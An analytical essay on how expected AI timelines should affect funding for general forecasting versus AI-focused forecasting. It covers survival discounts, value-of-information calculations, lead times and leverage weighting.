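AI might take priority over another project because AI could make the project's results worthless, or because work on AI could be more valuable. The research group Rethink Priorities addressed the first reason in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*. A commenter objected that the second is the usual reason for prioritising AI, and that plenty of other work might keep its value and still matter less than AI.

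The survival calculation measures only undercutting. Even at its lowest result, where a general project keeps 27% of its value, a general project that started out four times as valuable as an AI project would still be ahead. That comparison also favors the AI project by assuming that it loses no value. If AI arrives in year four, an eight-year plan to build a panel of AI forecasters will be too late, just as an eight-year plan to build a panel on epidemics will be.

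So moving from the slow curve to the fast one gives a funder a strong reason to prefer quick projects, but not yet a reason to prefer AI projects.

### Is the value really zero after arrival?

The calculation so far assumes that general forecasting is worthless from the day transformative AI arrives. This assumption is the most favourable to Lifland's side, but it is too strong.

The effects of transformative AI may take years to spread. In its essay, Rethink Priorities expects a patchy transition, slowed by energy, hardware, law and politics. For example, even if AI designed a cheap way to make cultured meat, companies would probably need years to build the plants. A commenter replied that AI could also speed up construction, and one of the essay's writers conceded that this part of the argument was weak and that law and custom were more likely obstacles. A delay of a few years would still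 make a large difference. If general forecasts stay useful for three years after arrival, the value left on the fast curve rises from 54% to 75% for the project whose benefits come in years 0 to 10, and from 27% to 41% for the one whose benefits come in years 5 to 15.

Some of the value may also last indefinitely. If a fraction r of each year's benefit remains after arrival, the formula becomes

expected value = Σ b(t) × [S(t) + r × (1 − S(t))]

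One commenter thought the essay attacked too extreme a claim and should have considered a loss of 50 to 90%. If 30% of the value remains after arrival, the project that produces its value in years 5 to 15 keeps 49% of its original value on the fast curve, instead of 27%. On the slow curve it keeps 87% instead of 81%. This change is small because a funder who expects late arrival expects less of the project's value to come afterwards.

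Clatterbuck, replying for Rethink Priorities, didn't want to replace one blanket rule with a milder one. She pointed out that AI might worsen a problem or raise the stakes of decisions made now, and either could increase a project's value. In the formula, r would then be greater than 1, and an earlier arrival would make the project worth more. Rethink Priorities (2026) allowed for this when it launched a fund that divides donations among causes. Its *Methodology* describes a separate AI multiplier for each recipient fund, which can be below or above 1. The model separately accounts for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's impact short, which is sensible because a forecasting project can't gain value after extinction.

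In some cases, r is plausibly above 1. One of the essay's writers suggested restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons. The restrictions do only moderate good while would-be attackers lack the knowledge to use the ingredients, but they become much more valuable if AI supplies that knowledge. Forecasts of outbreaks, or of whether a government will adopt such restrictions, would then become more valuable too. Wars and elections can matter more directly, since a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of advanced AI chips and an American election helps determine who regulates the companies that use them. A forecast of either event counts as general forecasting, even though its main use might be in preparing for AI.

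It is harder to say the same of better institutions. A government that regularly consults forecasts may handle the arrival of transformative AI, and the years after it, better than one that doesn't. But Lizka and West would count effects after such a transformation as roughly zero unless someone can give a specific reason to expect them to last. Their example is a pledge by McDonald's to use cage-free eggs, which might mean nothing in an economy where human labour has lost its value and McDonald's may no longer exist. They add that effects so far out could as easily be harmful as helpful. The claim that better institutions will matter more is too general to pass their test, but the claim that a particular emergency committee will be in charge during an AI crisis and already uses our forecasts might pass, at least for the crisis itself.

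AI can also raise the value of one benefit of a programme while lowering the value of another. A commenter under *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* noted that saving a life could become more valuable if AI later makes lives longer or better, while raising incomes would become less valuable if AI would soon make the recipients richer anyway. A forecast that helps a ministry prevent flu deaths this winter might therefore need no discount for AI, except for the risk that AI later kills the people who were saved.

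### When AI replaces the forecasters first

The discount could also be too small, because AI may become better and cheaper than human forecasters long before it becomes transformative. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch claims in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI already forecasts better than the best humans, though his company builds such systems and so has an interest in the claim.

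For a programme that trains human forecasters, the relevant survival probability is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived and AI has not made the trainees' skills redundant. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the skills become redundant, independent of when transformative AI arrives. On the slow curve, a programme that pays off in years 5 to 15 then keeps only 30% of its value, compared with 81% if transformative AI were the only risk. A funder who thinks transformative AI is decades away should be almost as wary of that programme as a funder who uses the fast curve.

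This is an argument against training people to do a job that software may soon do, but it only slightly weakens the case for general forecasting. A health ministry that already knows which questions to ask, and what it will do at each probability, can switch to an AI forecaster and keep using the same questions and plans. If AI makes good forecasts cheap, that preparation could become more valuable.

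### Short-range forecasts with a long-range purpose

In 2022 Linch Zhang, then at Rethink Priorities, proposed an early-warning forecasting centre, a standing team that would use short-range forecasts to spot the first signs of a global catastrophe. Zhang cared mainly about the very long-term future, but he didn't know how to make forecasts decades ahead much better, or how anyone could quickly tell whether an attempt was working. Short-range forecasting already had methods and ways to score the results. A team good at forecasting the next few weeks could give governments time to contain an outbreak or calm a nuclear crisis, and the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would last as long as the people saved and their descendants.

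A project called Sentinel works along these lines. According to the *Sentinel funding memo*, it had a foresight team of four, which published weekly reports, and a reserve emergency response team of ten. Once activated, the reserve team would look for the most useful thing to do, such as alerting people in a position to act, gathering data or putting up a website. A later proposal, *Sentinel*, referred to the reserve team as a past idea and priced an alert system at $130,000 to develop and run for its first twelve months. On the fast curve, early arrival would reduce the value of a year of warnings by about 7%, and a funder could decide each year whether to renew.

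To support the claim that a quick response can have lasting effects, *Case for emergency response teams* points out that people still take off their shoes at airports and that countries hit by SARS kept the habit of wearing face masks, decades after the events that started both. Backers of the idea had tried it during COVID-19 with a project called Epidemic Forecasting, whose members advised legislators. The examples show that measures adopted in a crisis can persist, but useless measures can persist too, and it isn't obvious that removing shoes at airports has been a success.

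An early-warning team must also watch for dangers from AI, since a catastrophe could start with AI as easily as in a laboratory or a missile silo. Only part of the team's budget goes to general forecasting, and that share can change from week to week. If the fast curve is right, its four members will spend more and more of their time on AI, and the funder won't have to move any money.

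## When a forecast about AI is worth paying for

A funder choosing between quick and slow projects could first pay for a better forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The value of that forecast depends on how it would change the funder's choice. Even an accurate forecast on an important subject has no value to a funder that would support the same projects regardless of the result.

### The value of information

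Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, defined the value of a piece of information as the gain from changing the choice you would otherwise have made. One of their cases is a clinic director who can test a new drug further before deciding whether to adopt it. If the result leaves the director's choice unchanged, it has no value. Before the test, nobody knows what the result will be, so the director has to average over the possibilities:

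value of a forecast = Σ P(z) × (best expected outcome after learning z) − (best expected outcome without the forecast)

Here z stands for each thing the forecaster might report. Subtracting the cost of the forecast gives the net gain from buying it.

Suppose a funder can support one of two projects. The quick one produces 10 units of value if transformative AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. The slow one produces 2 and 8. If p is the probability of early arrival, their expected values are:

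quick = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

slow = 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p

The two are equal when p is one third. Above that the funder should choose the quick project, and below it the slow one.

A funder that starts at 30% values the slow project at 6.2 and the quick one at 5.8, so it chooses the slow one. If it knew for certain which outcome would occur, it would always choose the better project and expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. Perfect information is therefore worth 8.6 − 6.2 = 2.4 units. No forecast can be worth more than this, so the funder can reject any that costs more than 2.4 without working out how accurate it would be.

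Now suppose a real forecaster is right 70% of the time, whether AI comes early or late. She predicts early arrival with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Half of those predictions will be correct, so hearing one raises the funder's probability from 30% to 50%. At 50% the slow project is worth 5 and the quick one 7, so the funder switches to the quick one and gains 2. If she predicts late arrival, the funder's probability falls to about 16% and it keeps the slow project. Her forecast is worth 0.42 × 2, or 0.84.

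A funder who starts with a 10% probability of early arrival gets nothing from the same forecaster, because her prediction of early arrival would raise that probability to only 21%, still below one third. She would have to be right more than about 82% of the time to change the funder's mind.

| Starting probability of early arrival | Choice without a forecast | Value of perfect information | Value of a forecast that is right 70% of the time |
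|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Slow | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30% | Slow | 2.4 | 0.84 |
| 50% | Quick | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 60% | Quick | 1.6 | 0 |

The 70% forecast has some value if the funder's initial probability of early AI is between about 18% and 54%. Lifland corrected his own figure from 10% to 15%, and both numbers are below that range. A funder at 60% should also ignore this forecaster, because the funder would still choose the quick project after a prediction of late arrival. Timeline forecasts are therefore most valuable to this funder when the choice is close, and a higher chance of early AI does not automatically make them more valuable.

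Additional forecasts vary in value. At a starting probability of 30%, a second independent forecaster who is also right 70% of the time adds only 0.08, because the funder now switches only when both predict early arrival. A third adds 0.35 by breaking ties. A forecaster who copies the first adds nothing.

A forecast is also worth more when more money depends on the decision. If one unit is worth $100,000, the first forecast is worth $84,000 to this funder. A funder making the same choice with ten times the money should be willing to pay up to $840,000 for the same report, which may have cost no more to write. A small foundation should usually read the free forecasts and let larger foundations commission new ones.

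The calculation can miss some benefits. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought a decision-maker had to use intuition to pick the options worth comparing before formal analysis could begin. If a forecaster's report leads a funder to think of a third project that is better than the other two, the calculation won't have counted that benefit. The calculation also assumes that the funder interprets the forecast correctly. A funder who treats a median of 2029 as a deadline, and drops a good project due to finish in 2030 for a worse one due to finish in 2028, would have been better off without the forecast.

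### The waste-of-effort argument

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities for three propositions about AI. These were that AGI would arrive by 2043, that it would arrive by 2100, and that, if it arrived by 2070, there would be a catastrophe from losing control of it.

Emrik (2022), in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, worried that the prize would draw people away from solving the problem. Someone could forecast everything about AGI perfectly and still do nothing to make it safer. Emrik also suspected that forecasting reaches diminishing returns sooner than safety research, but had no model to support this.

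The argument against paying for a forecast is strongest when safety research is the best option at every plausible date. Suppose a team's safety research produces 9 units of value if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late, while the team's next-best use of time produces 5 either way. Safety research is the better choice whatever the probability of early AI, so even perfect knowledge of the date would be worth nothing to the team.

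But a team certain that it should work on safety still has to choose what research to do. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if AI arrives soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) assumes that different strategies make sense under short and long timelines. If the team faces the quick-or-slow choice above, a timeline forecast could help it decide.

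Emrik anticipated this too, and thought the choice between safety strategies might depend mostly on whether each was technically plausible, in which case people should study that instead. The survival calculation gives a rough way to tell when he is right. To match a quick project, a slow project needed 3.2 times the benefit on the fast curve, 1.6 times on the middle curve and 1.2 times on the slow curve. Suppose the two projects would be equally useful if they worked. If the slow project is five times as likely to work, it is the better choice on all three curves, and a better timeline forecast would not change the decision. If it is only twice as likely to work, it is worse on the fast curve and better on the other two, so the choice depends on the timeline.

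Emrik also suggested that people learn how worthwhile a project is by doing it, which gives them some of the information a forecast would have provided. This is true of some questions. A team that spends a year on a safety method will learn a lot about whether the method works, but probably much less about when AGI will arrive.

Misha Yagudin replied that the information was very valuable to the Future Fund in particular, because it might make a major change and put almost all its money into AI if its estimate of the danger rose far enough. Nuño Sempere, himself a forecaster, added that somebody still has to work out how high a priority AI safety should be, and that forecasting is one way to do it. He also thought estimates of nuclear risk had affected some decisions.

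By that evening, Emrik had largely conceded. He now thought the facts of each case would probably outweigh his general arguments, which he had deliberately chosen from one side. He now argued that more forecasting is wasteful if your estimates already favour direct work and new evidence is unlikely to move them enough to change that. He accepted that the Future Fund might not be in that position.

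That restatement is correct and nearly the same as Raiffa and Schlaifer's rule. It also shows why the question in the original title has no general answer. The same forecast could be a waste of money for a safety researcher who would never work on anything else, but well worth its price to a foundation deciding whether to fund work on AI or malaria.

A few months before Emrik, Brundage (2022) argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that better timelines were less useful than they first appeared, partly because the easiest gains had already come from persuading people to take AGI this century seriously. The post now opens with a notice that Brundage no longer stands by it. He still thought that many of the right policies didn't depend much on the exact date, but had come to believe that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, and that someone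 has to show them credibly that it is.

Whether a forecast is worth paying for depends partly on whose decision it is meant to affect. An AI policy expert may already know what the government should do on any timeline, and so gain nothing from a better estimate. A minister who would act at a 20% chance of AGI within five years, but not at 5%, could gain a great deal from one. In that case, the expert should pay for a forecast the minister will trust, which may be quite different from the one the expert would find most interesting.

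### What an accurate timeline is worth to an AI safety funder

One decision that depends on timelines is how fast a funder already committed to AI safety should spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision and tentatively concludes that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. It estimates actual spending at no more than 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest.

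Cook then extended the model to estimate the value of a more accurate timeline. He used a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039, which was the Metaculus forecast at the time. For each, he calculated how a single funder controlling all the money for AI risk should best spend it over time on research and on putting the results into practice. He then estimated how well each schedule would do if the other timeline were correct, measured by the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for time.

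These are his results for a problem of medium difficulty, in which AGI would have a 10% chance of going well if it arrived that year:

| | Short timeline correct | Medium timeline correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best schedule for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best schedule for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who has planned for the medium timeline and becomes convinced of the short one can raise its score from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. The opposite correction raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. (Cook's opening summary gives the larger gain to the funder who moves to the short timeline, but his detailed results and discussion agree with the figures here.) In a second version, a community chooses between building up its skills and using them immediately, and the corresponding gains are 18% and 45%. Wrongly planning for an early arrival is the worse mistake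 in both versions, because the funder or community gives up growth it would have had time to use.

These percentages measure the gain to someone who was almost certain of the wrong timeline and then became almost certain of the right one. They don't measure the value of commissioning a forecast, because a funder doesn't know before buying one whether their current view is wrong, and a funder who is almost certain must think the forecast is unlikely to reverse that view.

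Cook's four scores set an upper limit on the expected gain from a forecast. If a funder gives each timeline a 50% chance, the medium schedule has an expected score of 0.175. Learning for certain which timeline was correct would raise this to (0.213 + 0.172) ÷ 2, or 0.1925, a gain of 10%. That is the most perfect information could add, because a schedule designed for the mixture could score above 0.175 without it. For a funder who is 90% confident in the short timeline, the limit is about 2%.

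In the model, Cook found little or no gain when the funder's confidence in the short timeline changed by less than ten percentage points. Raising that confidence from 25% to 50% brought the median of the combined forecast forward from 2033 to 2030, so ten points corresponds to roughly a year. A funder who tracks every one-year revision to a published median is therefore probably learning little that should change its spending.

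Cook based the inputs on his own guesses and expected smaller gains from a version that allowed for more uncertainty. The gains were largest when he assumed that making AGI go well was hard, and smallest when he assumed it was easy, since the funder would then do fairly well on any schedule. He also noted that actual spending was below the best rate even for the medium timeline. So a funder who believed the model in 2022 could have started spending faster without first deciding which timeline was right.

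Other models differ in more than their inputs. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. That maximum is the other model's minimum. The essay describes its own model as wrong, but the gap is still informative, because it shows that a funder could know the exact date of AGI and still not know how fast to spend. The funder might learn more by paying someone to find out why the two models differ.

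### Finding questions that would change someone's mind

A funder could ask forecasters whether a particular danger from AI will appear, or whether a safety method will work, instead of asking for dates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute paper, tested a way of finding such questions.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause. The interviewers then asked each person for events that they thought at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate. A "conditional tree" records these events and how the estimate would change along each branch. The researchers used the interviews to write 75 yes-or-no questions with clear criteria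 for each answer.

Eight forecasters, almost all of them official superforecasters, then estimated the probability of each event, and the risk of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. A question scored well if learning its answer would, on average, change the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk a lot.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a forecaster puts the risk at 2%. She thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happened, she would raise her estimate to 11%, and if it didn't, she would lower it to 1%. Her estimate would therefore move by an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. Another event would raise her estimate to 50%, but she gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Her estimate would then move by an average of only about 0.1 points, so a question about this event scores much lower than a question about the first.

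The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. The table gives the highest scores from each group, as percentages of the maximum possible score.

| Question | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | Interviews | 6.34% |
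| Will AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms or property by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning reach a set level by 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will pathogens capable of causing extinction be feasible by 2030? | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Will a major effort to align superintelligent AI succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |
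| Will a computer pass the Turing test in a long-running public bet? | Platforms | 0.27% |

The second question would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The ratio was eleven for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but this difference was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues caution that the study is small, with eight people making quick judgements about small probabilities. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users often choose questions because they care about the events themselves. Even so, the results suggest that a funder could learn much more from the same forecasters by giving them better questions.

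The study's "value of information" measures how much a forecast changes beliefs, while Raiffa and Schlaifer's measures how much it improves decisions, so the two can rank forecasts differently. In the quick-or-slow example, the 70% forecast moves a funder who starts at 60% by an average of 19 percentage points but is worth nothing to that funder. It moves a funder who starts at 30% by only 17 points but is worth 0.84.

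A high score makes a question a good candidate, but the funder still has to ask what anyone would do with the answer and should also check whose mind it would change. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the concerned experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether AI had been successfully aligned. The superforecasters' scores may therefore be a poor guide for a decision-maker who thinks like those experts.

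Another weakness of the top-scoring question is that a "yes" would come only after large numbers of people had died. The answer would reveal a lot about the risk of extinction. A forecast made years earlier would reveal less, but it could help prevent those deaths.

### Forecasts that arrive too early or too late

Lead time is the time between receiving a forecast and completing the action it was meant to guide. A ministry that needs two years to prepare for an AI emergency cannot use a perfect forecast delivered the day before. But a forecast made ten years ahead may be so uncertain that the ministry would be right to ignore it.

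Brundage connected this to David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling new technology. Governments often intervene too early, when they know too little, or too late, when it is harder to change anything. Gathering information in advance helps only up to a point. Brundage thought many details would be impossible to anticipate, and that knowing what was coming would often help little, because having an impact requires "being there" when it happens.

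To see how the two pressures combine, suppose a dangerous kind of AI has a 30% chance of arriving on a particular date. Full preparation takes a ministry two years and is worth 8 units if the AI arrives, but wastes 4 if it doesn't. If the ministry starts late, the benefit shrinks in proportion, so one year of preparation is worth 4 units, but a false alarm still wastes 4. The accuracy figures are invented and rise as the date approaches.

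| When the ministry receives the forecast | Chance that the forecast is right | Share of the benefit still available | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years before | 60% | 100% | 0.32 |
| 3 years before | 70% | 100% | 0.84 |
| 2 years before | 80% | 100% | 1.36 |
| 1 year before | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 6 months before | 95% | 25% | 0.43 |
| On the day | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Each value is the expected benefit of acting on a correct warning minus the expected cost of a false alarm. At two years it is 0.3 × 0.8 × 8 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 4, or 1.36. The value rises while accuracy improves and nothing else changes, then falls once the ministry starts to run out of time to act.

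When a forecast is worth most depends on how quickly the ministry can act. If it could prepare fully in six months, the forecast would be worth 1.88 a year before the date and 2.14 six months before. Writing the plan in advance could therefore raise the value of a forecast more than hiring better forecasters would. As AGI approaches, a forecast meant to guide a treaty will become useless long before one meant to guide an emergency order, because a treaty takes longer to arrange.

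Forecasters may also find it easier to write useful questions as AGI gets closer. A commenter under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* thought quick, pooled forecasts had a poor record so far but expected them to become quite useful for AI as AGI approached. Important questions would then depend less on long chains of abstract reasoning, and there would be many smaller questions that superforecasters can answer.

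The time it takes to produce a forecast also matters. The conditional-trees project began in May 2022 and published its report in August 2024, 27 months later. On the fast curve from the survival calculation, transformative AI has a 27% chance of arriving within 27 months. If a reader then needed another year to act, the chance of it arriving before they had finished would be 36%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews for most uses of their method, with only one or two questions taken from each, which should also save time.

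Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to proceed in steps and choose policies that governments could reverse. This can make a forecast unnecessary. Suppose the ministry finds a version of its preparations that is cheaper to cancel, so that a false alarm costs 1 unit instead of 4. With a 30% chance of the dangerous AI arriving, starting now has an expected value of 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 1, or 1.7. If a forecaster who is right 70% of the time predicted that the AI would not arrive, the chance would fall to about 16%. The preparations would still be worth making, so the ministry can start without paying for her forecast.

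## Whether to give extra weight to early-arrival scenarios

A 20% chance that AI arrives early doesn't mean that preparing for early arrival deserves a fifth of the effort. A year of someone's work might achieve far more if AI comes in two years than if it comes in twenty, or far less. Writers on AI strategy call this leverage: how much difference a unit of effort makes if AI arrives at a given date. The weight a funder should put on each scenario is then

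weight = probability × leverage

If a funder gives early arrival a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, and thinks effort achieves four times as much in the early case, the two scenarios matter equally. Each scenario's weight is its probability multiplied by what effort achieves in it, which gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. If p is the chance of early arrival, the weights are equal when effort achieves (1 − p) ÷ p times as much in the early case as in the late one. That ratio is 9 when p is 10%, about 5.7 at 15% and 1 at 50%.

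Higher early leverage makes slow AI projects less attractive than they looked in the survival calculation. In this example, a project that would finish too late for early arrival keeps 80% of its value on probabilities alone, but only half once we count leverage. To match a project that works in both cases, it has to be twice as good, instead of 1.25 times as good.

Leverage can also be a reason to move money from general forecasting to AI forecasting. In this example, an AI forecast that is equally useful for either arrival date is worth 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 units, compared with 1 unit if leverage were the same in both cases. A forecast of this winter's flu gains nothing, because the number of beds a hospital needs doesn't depend on how close AI is. But leverage raises the AI forecast's value by only 60%, so a funder who considered a general project twice as valuable as an AI project before accounting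 for leverage would still prefer the general project.

### The case for higher leverage early

In a 2026 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recommended planning for a wide range of arrival dates, which he calls broad timelines. In the main reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought that most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance of AI fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

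Greenblatt argued that few people are working on the problem now, and that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. He also expected early arrival to be riskier, so he thought most kinds of work could achieve more in that case. Finally, he thought people plan better when a danger feels close and concrete.

Greenblatt was discussing AI work in general, so applying his arguments to forecasting is an inference. His point about today's world carries over well. A forecaster writing questions about 2028 can name the companies, the regulators and probably the president. They can't do that for 2040, and may spend months on a regulator that no longer exists by then. His point about concrete planning is weaker, because he described its benefits as mostly psychological and a forecaster can be just as wrong about a detailed scenario as about a vague one.

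Greenblatt added that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. One commenter doubted that short-timeline work does little harm if AI comes later, because AI companies have used the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. A forecasting report seems much less likely to do such harm, though it can still go out of date.

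### What other people will do

The argument from neglect has a formal version. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with safety work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years later. Because nobody knew how hard either problem was, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra year is worth less the more work a problem will receive. In his model:

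value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p_early ÷ p_late) × (n_early ÷ n_late) × (r_late ÷ r_early)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n measures how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort each problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, implying that extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely. But estimates of the effort ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, which gives products from about 0.5 to 9.9 with the other two medians unchanged. His early period ran to 2035, so a funder comparing 2028 with 2035 can use his formula but would need new estimates.

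To see why neglect matters so much, suppose today's funders have 100 units to spend, and later funders will add 300 if AI comes late. Early arrival has a 20% chance, each scenario needs separate work, and everything else is equal. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, today's funders should spend 80 units on early arrival and 20 on late arrival. Early arrival then gets 20% of the 400 total units, which matches its probability. If later funders would add only 100 units, today's funders should spend 40 on early arrival.

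The share of effort given to early-arrival scenarios should shrink if other people are already covering them. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly towards early arrival, though he admits that he doesn't know their full portfolio. A commenter disagreed, saying that researchers working on AI problems other than alignment almost never consider how anyone would solve them on a short timeline.

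The same check could produce a different result for forecasting. AI Futures Project, Metaculus and LEAP already publish forecasts about AI over the next few years, so the question of when AGI will arrive is probably not neglected. But there may be no other forecasts of how a particular health ministry would cope with an AI emergency in 2028.

### Ord's case for a wide range

Ord defines transformative AI loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks everyone should have a wide distribution because experts continue to disagree, and anyone with a narrow one is assuming that many equally well-informed people are wrong.

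He accepts that early arrival deserves somewhat more attention than its probability suggests, since we would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society give it too little, but he worries that AI risk specialists may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

Ord expects writing a book, for example, to take about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He also helped to found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities and had more than 10,000 members 17 years after it began in 2009. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

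The 80% figure doesn't account for leverage, which is how much more effort achieves if transformative AI arrives early. If effort achieves four times as much in the early case, the book keeps only half its weighted value. Ord acknowledges that the neglect of AI work today can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. His examples are also successes, and someone who started an organisation in 2009 that closed in 2012 would draw a different lesson. Still, many slow projects remain the better choice after a 50% discount, because a person's best option is often several times better than their next best.

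### Time to grow

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out a model of which work to do early and which to postpone. People are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, so specific research done decades ahead may address the wrong problem, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. Ord thought such research could have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later.

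Some work gains from an early start. Training gives people more years to use a skill, and recruitment brings in people who recruit others. A change of direction saves more the sooner it happens. Some projects also have steps that must be done one after another. Ord thought work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early.

When Ord wrote this, a survey of experts had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, about 25 years away. If such AI is instead three years away, the difficulty of foreseeing which specific research will be useful is much less of a problem, and recruitment has little time to compound, so the same model favours direct work. In a later addendum, Ord also accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument for doing some direct work early as a hedge.

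In a 2026 Forethought research note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has historically grown by roughly 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between 2.1 and 6 over the eight years from 2027 to 2035.

A funder whose investment grows sixfold gains nothing by waiting if the whole field also grows sixfold, because on the logarithmic assumption an extra unit of work is then worth about a sixth as much. A funder should therefore ask whether its project will grow faster than the field. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, extra work today raises all future work in the same proportion, so the effort ratio drops out and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. His colleagues' median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on late arrival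 is then about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival, which reverses his earlier result.

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if transformative AI arrives soon, while funders have more if it arrives closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations would have to hire and train staff.

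Forecasting probably has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Gooen counts roughly 30 full-time technical people in the field. A funder who doubled the budget for urgent AI forecasts might mostly bid for the same people's time. But a forecaster who already knows AI well can change what she works on this week.

### Whether an early outcome can still change

A very dangerous situation may be almost impossible to improve, so high risk doesn't always mean high leverage. Suppose a project raises the odds of a good outcome by 10%. If the chance of a good outcome was 50%, it rises by 2.4 percentage points. If it was 90%, it rises by 0.8 points, and if it was 5%, by 0.5 points. Greenblatt's risk argument therefore works if early arrival raises the danger from 10% to 50%. But if early arrival raises it from 50% to 95%, the near-certainty of disaster is a reason to give early arrival less weight.

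Preventing a disaster is also worth more if the future afterwards is better, so Forethought multiplies the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover by the expected value of a future without one. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated that value for full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Taylor's figures were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, on a scale where 1 would be close to the best possible future, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

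Taylor and MacAskill both rated 2035 highest. They thought a very early arrival would make it more likely that a tiny group seizes power, and a late one would give authoritarian countries more influence. To have the same leverage as work aimed at 2035, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce takeover risk by 29% more on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's. If the early and late cases in the 20% example were 2027 and 2035, early work would have to reduce risk about five or six times as much as late work to have four times the leverage.

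These numbers are very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their more durable point is that leverage depends on what happens after the immediate problem is solved. They think work to improve a future without AI takeover probably has the most leverage when AI is more than ten years away, partly because takeover is then less likely to wipe out the gains. Greenblatt didn't accept a similar argument, but he said it was the opposing argument he was most sympathetic to. For forecasting, this suggests addressing questions about losing control of AI earlier, while questions about how governments will share its benefits can wait longer.

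### Putting a number on leverage

Few people have published a leverage ratio that a funder could use. Trevor Levin did in *Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's blog. He starts with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some of those decisions come before a milestone such as AGI and some come after it. He then takes rough shares for each period, supplied by Greenblatt, multiplies them by his own guesses about leverage, and rescales the results to total 100%.

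| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

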